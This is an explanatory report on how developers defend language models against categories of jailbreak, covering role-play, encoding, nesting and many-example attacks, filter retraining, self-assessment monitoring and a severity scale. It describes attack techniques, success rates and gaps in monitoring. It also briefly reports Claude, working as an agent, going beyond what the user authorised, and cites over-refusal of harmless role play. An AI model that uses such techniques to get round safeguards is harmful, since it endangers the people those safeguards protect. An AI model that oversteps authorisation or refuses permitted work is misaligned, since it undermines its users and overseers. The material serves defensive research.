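# Defending AI models against categories of jailbreak: filters, training and policy, and what each costs

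## What a jailbreak category is and where a developer can respond

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like making a chemical weapon or writing ransomware. The models usually refuse when a user asks plainly, but they sometimes answer when the same request is disguised.

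Developers can respond to these disguises one at a time or by category. An attack category is a group of jailbreaks that share a technique, whatever the harmful subject. For each category, a developer can adjust a filter that screens the conversation, change the model's training, or revise the policy, meaning the written rules on what the model may do and for whom. Each of these responses can fail by letting new variants through or by refusing harmless requests.

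### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns to refuse requests through training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it will continue toxic text as readily as any other. Developers then train it on sample answers written by people, so that it behaves like an assistant. Finally, people score or rank alternative answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and developers train the model to favour the answers those people prefer. Refusals come mainly from the ratings for harmlessness. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it refuses most reliably when a request resembles them.

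Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version of a prompt that the model has learned to refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the same thing as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour changes with the wording even though the harmful intent stays the same.

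Blocking individual prompts does little against this, because an attacker can reword a prompt without limit. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses). Most of the simple techniques worked on a minority of the requests. Combinations of them worked far more often, and at least one attack succeeded for every request on each model. On a further 317 requests, an attacker choosing from only the three strongest attacks would have succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

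Real attackers also respond to what the developer does. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observe that people keep modifying an existing jailbreak until it passes the updated defence, which makes them adaptive attackers. Peng and colleagues argue for defences that block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a handful of examples, and they test such defences on held-out variants, which are forms of an attack that they kept out of training.

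### Technique and subject

Jailbreaks can be sorted in two ways: by what the attacker wants and by how the attacker tries to get it. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treated these as independent dimensions, since attackers can use one technique for many harms or many techniques for one harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) also separates them, using twelve attacks to transform 24 harmful requests in each of eleven subjects, from violent crime to privacy.

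Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guarding the Guardrails* that many deployed filters work from lists of harmful subjects. Such a filter is trained to recognize dangerous content, so it is little use when the early turns of a conversation look innocent and the dangerous part arrives late. If jailbreaks are labeled by technique instead, the developer can see what to repair, but still has to ask what the jailbreak unlocks and how severe the result would be.

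Six groups of technique come up again and again:

- Role play asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, where its usual limits supposedly do not apply.
- Encoding and translation put the request into a cipher, an odd spelling or another language.
- Nesting places the request inside a different task, such as completing a document.
- Gradual escalation moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns, each a small step from the last.
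- Many-example attacks fill the context, the text a model reads before it answers, with samples of an assistant complying.
- Splitting breaks the request into pieces that look harmless apart and leaves the model to reassemble them.

Researchers have not agreed on one list of jailbreak categories. Giarrusso and colleagues sort attacks into seven families, including persuasion and false claims of special privileges, which they refined using 1,364 conversations in which students attacked an Italian model. Maple and colleagues use eight categories. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of filters, uses three: obfuscation, psychological tricks and manipulation of structure. The boundaries are also blurry because a jailbreak usually combines several techniques, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes. Maple and colleagues therefore classify each attack by its dominant mechanism. This makes it possible to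 count the attacks in each category, but a fix for the dominant technique may leave the others working.

Some groups of attacks work better than others. Across eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, Maple and colleagues obtained unsafe responses to 35.7% of role-play and template attacks and 32.8% of attacks that put the request in a structured wrapper, the closest match to nesting. Encoding tricks, blunt instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The benchmark covers only single prompts, so it doesn't measure gradual escalation.

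### Why the techniques work

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, and most later writing on the subject starts from them.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In one test, the prompt included style rules that left hardly any room for a refusal, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the 32 requests. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules to invite the usual apologies, the figure fell to zero. This supports the explanation, because the attack worked only when the instructions conflicted with refusing.

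The second is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities. A model picks up ciphers, rare languages and odd formats from its enormous first round of training, but the safety examples are far fewer and mostly in ordinary prose. The model may therefore answer a request in cipher that it would refuse in ordinary prose. Wei and colleagues found that one encoding drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of requests and from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of the requests, apparently because it could not read the encoding, so its lower rate does not mean it was more careful.

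Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what training optimises, and safety training must cover each new ability a model gains. They also argued that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a cipher would miss requests written in it.

Both explanations have held up reasonably well, with amendments. Peláez-González and colleagues keep the two and add a third, lack of robustness, for harmful areas that safety training covered with too few examples, so that a small change to the prompt is enough to make the model comply. Thin coverage differs from no coverage only in degree, so the addition seems more like a refinement of the second explanation than a rival to it. Maple and colleagues use the GPT-3.5 pattern, which other researchers have since documented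 repeatedly, to qualify their own results. Low success rates for encoded requests may mean that some of the tested models failed to decode them, in which case a more capable successor could be more vulnerable.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how differently three families of models represented the two internally. When role play succeeded, the difference was still strong at the request itself but faded at the point where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes at that point restored refusals, which is good evidence that the fading contributes to the failure. So under role play the models still represent the harm internally, but the link between that representation and refusal weakens. This makes the competing-objectives account more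 specific about where the failure occurs. *HARC* (2026) similarly found that signals for harmfulness and for refusal separate in certain layers of two small models, and suggested that some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal signal.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a part of the role-play prompt that had little effect alone could matter a good deal when combined with the others. A developer who blocks one telltale phrase may therefore remove a part the attack doesn't need.

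It is still unclear how jailbreaks work inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that attack success had a correlation of 0.46 with changes in the route information takes through the network, but no significant correlation with how far safety features were suppressed. This is weak evidence against suppression, but it is a reason not to assume that every jailbreak works by turning off a single safety mechanism.

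### Where a developer can respond

A system like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), built at the developer Anthropic, can stop a request at three points. The prompt first goes through an input filter. A filter is a separate classifier that scores prompts, responses or both, and blocks text that scores above a set threshold. If the prompt passes, the model reads it and may refuse because of its training. If the model starts to answer, an output filter scores the response token by token as it appears and can stop it midway. After a block, the user may see a refusal. Anthropic's biology safeguards instead send the blocked request to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback.

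Developers can change filters faster than the other parts because they don't have to change the model. Sharma and colleagues generate training data for their filters from a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted content that they can revise when a new threat appears. Filters also make mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes jailbreak them. The company therefore set a large safety margin for its model Claude Fable 5, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

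Training changes the model's own behaviour, and the change stays with the model wherever it runs, but the drawbacks are greater. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) lists them in a review of defences: retraining is expensive, can make the model less useful, may not work against unfamiliar jailbreaks, and can make the model refuse too much.

Policy, which has no fixed place on the path, determines what the filter and the model should stop, and for which users. The hard cases are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, both security professionals running authorised tests and criminals breaking into systems write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic blocks exploit writing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It is less strict about finding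 flaws that other widely available models can also find, because that work helps defenders. Under this policy, Anthropic may not need to fix anything when a prompt gets Fable 5 to find an easy flaw.

The most urgent jailbreaks to fix are universal ones, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on these because a dangerous project such as making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. A technique that works on one question in ten would help a novice much less.

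### Counting successes and mistakes

Suppose a developer tests a system on 200 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 harmless requests, and gets these invented results:

| Outcome | Jailbreak attempts | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter blocks it | 150 | 80 |
| Model refuses | 30 | 40 |
| Model answers, nothing harmful | 8 | 9,880 |
| Model gives a harmful response | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 10,000 |

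The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful response, here 12 out of 200, or 6%. A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks, which happened 80 times, or for 0.8% of harmless requests. Over-refusal is the model itself refusing harmless requests, which happened 40 times, or 0.4%. Users cannot easily tell these two apart, but the developer has to, because adjusting the filter won't reduce over-refusal and retraining the model won't reduce false positives. Together they affect 1.2% of harmless requests, so a service that receives a million of these a day would turn away 12,000.

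The attack success rate depends on how a study defines success. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any response short of an explicit refusal, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. Some models also give unsafe answers to plain requests, so the rate under attack means little without a baseline. In their benchmark, the unsafe share rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. When they checked their automated judge against human labels, it had labelled 16.4% of harmful responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and they warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

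A poor defence can also have a low rate. A system that refused everything would score zero, and Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is benign. Claude v1.3 seems to have been an early case. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play wrapping, and it complied with all 32 harmful requests when the attacker could choose another technique.

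## Grouping reported attacks and ranking their severity

Developers usually see jailbreaks as individual cases, such as a prompt from an outside researcher or a strange run of requests from one account. Before they can fix a category, they have to collect these cases, group related ones and decide which group to address first.

### Where the cases come from

Bug bounties invite outsiders to report flaws, usually for payment. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. 0DIN runs a bounty programme that covers models from several vendors. Under the rules in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a submission qualifies if the model's response scores at least 70% on a test for prohibited content. This cut-off saves reviewers time but may discard partial successes that a more persistent attacker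 would have completed.

Developers also run red teams. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse drew on large-scale human red teaming and a bounty. It also gave early results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. Uplift trials test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Some of the search for weaknesses is now automated. According to Radar Digital's October 2026 article *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, an automated system at Anthropic did better than human participants in all but one test and found weaknesses in the company's safety classifiers within 48 hours.

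Criminals don't report their own attacks, so developers also search past conversations. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) described Clio, an early tool that extracts features from each conversation, looks for trends across conversations and can identify new threat actors. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues used a model to summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, so that reviewers could see patterns that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reports using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to which techniques are most common.

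Monitoring can also miss whole streams of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, because filters that were off could not flag any of those chats. Anthropic also keeps no conversations from some business customers, and in November 2026 it began a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for them. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system flags misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. The customer learns of the misuse, but the developer may have fewer examples from which to build a category.

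### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026 and published in October. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

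*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account of the method by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the user doesn't see the assessment and that it doesn't enter the rest of the conversation. According to the article, the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory. A separate classifier has to read everything again, which can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

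On Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it ranked as high priority. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, though a flag does not block anything. The stronger classifier is a model working from instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier and leaves out any misuse that both missed. The two may well miss the same things, since Anthropic trained Claude to make these assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 notes that Claude will also miss what Mythos Preview misses.

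A 1% error rate also produces many false flags. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Anthropic addresses this by looking for repeated flags. Each night the system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. Random errors should be spread across customers, while sustained misuse produces many flags for one customer. Legitimate security firms would also accumulate flags, so an administrator can add a list of authorised research targets to the instruction, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

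The method has found serious misuse that other tools missed. 凤凰网 reports that it caught more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, Anthropic used it to find a group that was automating scams with Claude's coding tool, in which the swindler first wins the victim's trust. It also found attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases where Claude, working as an agent, had gone beyond what the user authorised.

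Most of these findings are kinds of harm, but a developer needs to know the technique to fix a jailbreak. The assessment helps by recording whether Claude refused. A conversation that Claude rates as harmful, and in which it did not refuse, may be a jailbreak, or Claude may have answered a plain request that it should have turned down. A person or another model still has to read the conversation to see how the user disguised the request.

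Self-assessment should also catch unfamiliar harms. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude caught those harms almost as well as before, including at least 80% of the fraud. In a separate comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, again at a 1% false-positive rate. This fits the argument of *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that spotting misuse is a capability and that developers should use stronger models for it. But new jailbreaks more often disguise a familiar subject than introduce a new one, and removing subjects from the training data does not test whether Claude can recognize new disguises.

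In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) thinks self-assessment is weak against disguised attacks, because a prompt that has led the model to cooperate may also lead it to judge the exchange harmless. A small separate filter is less able to interpret the exchange, but the attacker's framing has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects developers to keep both methods.

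When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 explains that attackers learn from a block which wording failed, and can then try again. That is a good reason to run the method silently, as Anthropic does, but the test cannot show how much of the remaining success came from attackers adapting and how much from jailbreaks corrupting the self-assessments.

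### How broad to make a category

After collecting reports of attacks, the developer has to decide how broad each group should be. In three hypothetical reports, one user got working malware by asking for a screenplay about a hacker, another got a poison recipe from a character in a novel, and a third got a script for defrauding pensioners by having the model narrate a game.

A category called "screenplays about hackers" would cover the first report but miss the other two and whatever the first user tries next. "Requests for fiction" would cover all three, but it would also include harmless requests from novelists. A category like "fiction in which a character gives instructions that would work outside the story" is more useful because it describes what the attacks share and harmless stories lack. It is also harder for a filter to apply, since the filter has to judge both the fictional framing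 and the content.

Attackers reuse techniques across subjects, which is a reason to let a category cover more than one subject. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that attackers who have a technique that works for illegal drugs will try it on biological weapons next. A developer who filed the first report under drugs would then have to discover the technique again. Refusing everything that resembles the technique isn't a good solution either, because it blocks harmless requests, such as the role play that Claude v1.3 refused.

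One way to handle this is to label each prompt twice, once for its goal and once for its framing. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a filter built on this principle in an October 2026 talk for SecWest, which runs security conferences. The filter predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what the user is after and what framing disguises it. With both labels, a developer can lay out the failures in a grid. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of 100 test attacks got past a filter:

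| Goal | No disguise | Role play | Encoding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware | 3 | 41 | 6 |
| Fraud | 5 | 38 | 4 |
| Weapons | 2 | 44 | 35 |

Role-play attacks get past the filter on all three subjects, so the developer should treat them as one category and collect examples from each subject. Encoding works only for weapons requests, probably because the filter was trained on too little encoded text about weapons. A rule against all encoded text would be far too broad, since programmers often paste encoded data into prompts. If each report had only one label, such as "weapons" or "encoding", the developer couldn't see which techniques work on which subjects.

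The developer also needs a second grid, for harmless requests. A novelist's prompt combines a role-play framing with an innocent goal, and blocks in that cell suggest that the filter has learned to react to the framing alone. Bolloju's team feeds missed attacks and false positives back into training, and releases a new version only if the filter still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives under a set limit. Testing on new variants should expose categories that are too narrow, and the false-positive limit should expose those that are too broad, provided that the test set includes harmless requests in the same framing.

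Bolloju's team tests its own filter with automated attackers that combine several framings in one prompt, so a single attack can belong in more than one column of the grid. The attackers also produce so many findings that sorting out the false alarms becomes a separate problem.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer with several open categories needs an order in which to fix them. In July 2026, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. The company noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a given jailbreak is. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and it scores a jailbreak on four axes:

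| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A technique that carries over to many tasks | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
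| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work | A great deal of skill and effort |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The technique is public, or as good as public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization, the first and third axes, are easy to confuse because both involve skill. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output would help even expert hackers. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs, so a technique that produces excellent attack code can still score low on this axis if only a practised prompter can make it work. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs hacking expertise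 to tell good results from bad.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines whether the jailbreak is rated low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

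Because the scores are added together, quite different jailbreaks can receive the same severity level. A powerful technique that one trusted researcher has reported in confidence scores zero for discoverability, so it may rank alongside a much weaker trick that is widely shared online. That ranking is reasonable for deciding what to fix this week, but it could change overnight if the technique leaked.

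To allow for cases that the sum underrates, the draft lets assessors raise the computed level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible grounds for raising it. One is that a single output is alarming enough on its own, such as an unknown and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the developer has no fix in prospect because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model. A third is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed findings. The second ground ties severity to repair time, since attackers have less time to exploit a category that filters can handle within a day than one that needs months of retraining.

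### The Log4Shell example

Capability gain depends on what else attackers can use, so it changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, made public in December 2021, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

The company imagines three scenarios in which a jailbroken model finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it, so the jailbreak gives attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere and rates as severe. The third uses a present-day model. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

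Other developers have run into the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set, partly because capabilities that are advanced today may become common in defensive work.

In the Log4Shell case, the scanners that make the jailbreak worthless also protect the servers. But a jailbreak's score can fall when defenders have not caught up. Suppose that a rival company releases a model with weak safeguards that can find flaws nobody has patched. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find those flaws now adds little to what attackers have, so its capability gain falls even though the public is in more danger. The lower score is still a sensible guide to what Anthropic should repair first, since fixing Fable 5 would take little away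 from an attacker who can switch models, but it does not mean that the world has become safer.

A low score is also based only on what the jailbreak has produced so far. A technique that has revealed only Log4Shell might later reveal a new vulnerability, and its capability gain and breadth would then need to be reassessed. A developer who closes the report at CJS-0 should be confident that someone has tried the technique on harder targets.

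### Other scales and the problem of self-grading

0DIN has its own scale, called JEF, which runs from 0 to 10. The score rises with the number of models and vendors a tactic affects, how easily an attacker can adapt it to other subjects, and how dangerous the output is. To measure the output, 0DIN runs the tactic on seven test tasks, from drug synthesis and nerve agents to reproducing copyrighted books, and scores how much prohibited content the model produces on a scale from 0 to 100.

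Broader jailbreaks score higher on both scales, but the two would rate many jailbreaks differently. JEF measures how much forbidden material a jailbreak produces, while a CJS rating depends first on whether the attacker could have got that material elsewhere. JEF scores also rise when a jailbreak works on several vendors' models, which none of the four CJS axes measures. A tactic that makes a dozen companies' models produce well-known material could therefore score well on JEF and get CJS-0. JEF suits a bounty programme with many companies to warn, while CJS is better suited to a single developer assessing how much its own model adds to the danger.

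0DIN and CJS also differ in who does the scoring. 0DIN grades other companies' models, and researchers can run its tests on their own results before submitting them. Under CJS, a developer can score jailbreaks of its own models, and it has an obvious interest in low scores when governments read them. The floor rule helps a little, because the developer cannot argue a computed score down afterwards, but most of the judgement happens earlier, when each axis is scored. Capability gain is the axis most open to bias, since the assessor has to decide which existing tools count as comparable, and a zero on that axis determines the overall score.

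Self-assessment raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because Claude judges conversations it took part in. The Next Web reports that Anthropic went further elsewhere, giving a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether one of the company's draft risk reports left out or misrepresented what the company knew. Claude began its review by pointing out its own conflict of interest.

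Outsiders have had few ways to check. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* notes that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, and calls for much more thorough study of how robust those systems are. A simpler check for severity scores would be for a second party to score the same reports without seeing the developer's scores. Anthropic has asked academics, governments and other companies to criticise the draft, and its HackerOne programme at least means that some of the people who find the jailbreaks will have their own view of how serious they are.

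## Retraining a filter from a few examples of an attack

Once a developer has picked a category to fix, the quickest repair is usually to retrain the filter. The developer has only a handful of examples of a new attack, but the filter must also catch versions that nobody has sent yet. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a method for this called rapid response. They doubted that anyone could build a defence that would hold from the start, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release.

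### From one attack to a retrained filter

The method starts when the developer notices a successful attack. A language model then writes many more attacks of the same kind, which Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one attack at a time. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

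Next, they combined 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned (further trained) the filter Llama Guard 2 on this data. Llama Guard 2 can check both prompts and responses, but in their setup it checked only the user's prompt.

Finally, they reset the threshold. Training on thousands of attacks can raise a filter's scores for all prompts, so it blocks more harmless prompts as well as more attacks. If a filter blocked 1% of harmless prompts before retraining and 3% afterwards, they would raise the threshold until it blocked 1% again. Any remaining improvement in stopping attacks would then come from distinguishing them from harmless prompts more accurately.

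Peng and colleagues tested the method on six strategies, each with a held-out variant:

| Strategy | Form seen in training | Held-out variant |
|---|---|---|
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | A second model rewrites the prompt until the target complies | The rewriting also translates and misspells words |
| Nesting | The request sits inside a table or program to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
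| Changed rules | The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The prompt adds another instruction that conflicts with refusing |
| Many examples | Samples of compliance fill the context | The prompt contains more samples |
| Gradual escalation | The conversation approaches the subject over several turns | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two codes | The request is in a third code |

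The training attacks came from 100 harmful requests. The tests used a different 100 for the attack forms seen in training and another 100 for variants of those forms. The filter guarded GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn.

### Fine-tuning compared with cheaper methods

Fine-tuning the filter on one example of each strategy cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the forms those examples covered and 93.6% on held-out variants. At those rates, an attack that used to work half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time as a variant.

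Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with four other ways to use the same generated attacks:

- For pattern matching, a model wrote a text pattern for each attack and revised it up to five times, until it matched the attack and none of a set of harmless prompts.
- An embedding classifier turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model separated attacks from harmless prompts.
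- A third method left the filter as it was and put the five most similar known attacks into its prompt as examples.
- The last method added a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt, so that the model itself would refuse.

Pattern matching did very well on the seen forms, where one example of each strategy cut attack success more than fifteenfold. It did much worse on the variants, as did the embedding classifier. Patterns probably do worse on variants because they describe an attack's wording. Many attackers keep the same frame and change only the harmful request inside it, so a pattern taken from one attack will match many later ones. The held-out variants change the frame, so a pattern written for one code, for example, won't match an attack in another, even though the trick is the same.

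The fine-tuned filter was already a language model trained to recognize harmful content, and it probably learned something more general about the disguise. Peng and colleagues didn't test this directly, but putting examples in the same model's prompt also worked better on the variants than patterns or embeddings did. The added reminder sometimes worked better on variants than on the original forms, perhaps because it doesn't depend on the attack's wording.

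Matching prompts against known attacks is still attractive because a developer can update the list without retraining anything. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each prompt by its similarity to the three closest stored attacks, then checks it against summaries of attack strategies taken from research papers. If an attack passes these checks but a later check on the response catches it, the system stores the prompt. The system started with no stored attacks, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

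With a full store, it caught every attack built on two well-known fixed templates. Against PAIR, which writes fresh text each time, it caught 70% to 77% of attacks, depending on the target model. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness in pattern matching, though the summaries of strategies may have reduced it here.

### The number and quality of generated attacks

To test how much the generated attacks contributed, Peng and colleagues also trained the filter on copies of the original examples alone. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time across the seen forms and variants, compared with about 1.3% when the training set came from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. The two training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the variety of the attacks.

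Using a stronger writing model helped less. Moving from the weakest model tested (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by about 40%, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

A filter trained on a thousand copies of one attack cannot separate the strategy from the particular request or wording. If the examples apply the same strategy to different harmful requests, the strategy is what they have in common. Even a modest model can write such examples, because it only has to copy a strategy. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's general ability, measured by a knowledge test, may matter less than how varied its attacks are, how closely they resemble the real attacker's and how rarely it refuses to write them.

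Some of the generated attacks were defective. In one case the model garbled a coded message, and in another it turned a request for a weapon into a request for a household alarm. Training the filter on harmless requests labelled as attacks could teach it to block the framing itself.

A filter can also improve a lot from a small, carefully checked training set. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on just 400 examples, half of them harmless, each with a short explanation of the correct verdict. In a test of about 6,800 prompts, their best filter caught 93.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 54.2% and 2.2% for Llama Guard 2. Training the same model in a different way raised its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1.6%, which would block 15,000 more requests in every million harmless ones. The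 false positive rate may be higher in real use, because the harmless test prompts were invented everyday questions that looked unlike the attacks.

### Choosing the harmless prompts

The same problem affects the refusal figures in *Rapid Response*. Fine-tuning barely increased refusals on WildChat, but the filter had also trained on WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen that data before fine-tuning, so part of the result may come from the filter getting used to one kind of traffic. Their version of WildChat also leaves out inappropriate content, which removes many of the borderline requests that a filter is most likely to block by mistake. A developer whose customers are novelists or security testers could see many more false positives.

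A threshold that suits one kind of traffic can work badly on another. Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a public filter from Meta, caught 98.2% of jailbreaks but also flagged 99.8% of harmless prompts. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested PromptGuard on other data and adjusted the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless prompts. It still caught 86.9% of the jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differ, but it suggests that the filter could distinguish attacks fairly well and that the threshold caused many of the false alarms.

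The best harmless examples are written in the same style as the attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that derives rewriting rules from examples of a new jailbreak and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests. About half of the new training data is therefore harmless requests in the attack's style. Most of these are ordinary requests, but between 20% and 30% are borderline, so the filter has to judge what the user wants and cannot rely on style or topic.

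Sangfor's original filter caught 97.4% of role-play attacks, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role play. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless prompts. A developer who measured only attack success would have missed how often the original filter blocked harmless role play.

### Rapid response in production

Sangfor's system is the closest current counterpart to rapid response, and the company has used it as the main way to update its filter since April 2026. For each new jailbreak, staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Peng and colleagues needed only one example per strategy, but they worked with known attacks.

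Language models then write about 4,000 prompts, check the labels, and send faulty prompts back for repair. The system runs the current filter on each prompt eight times. It keeps every prompt that the filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter on the selected prompts and those from earlier rounds.

The new filter goes into service only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts. The system gives the filter another round of corrective training if it falls a little short, and generates new data if it falls well short.

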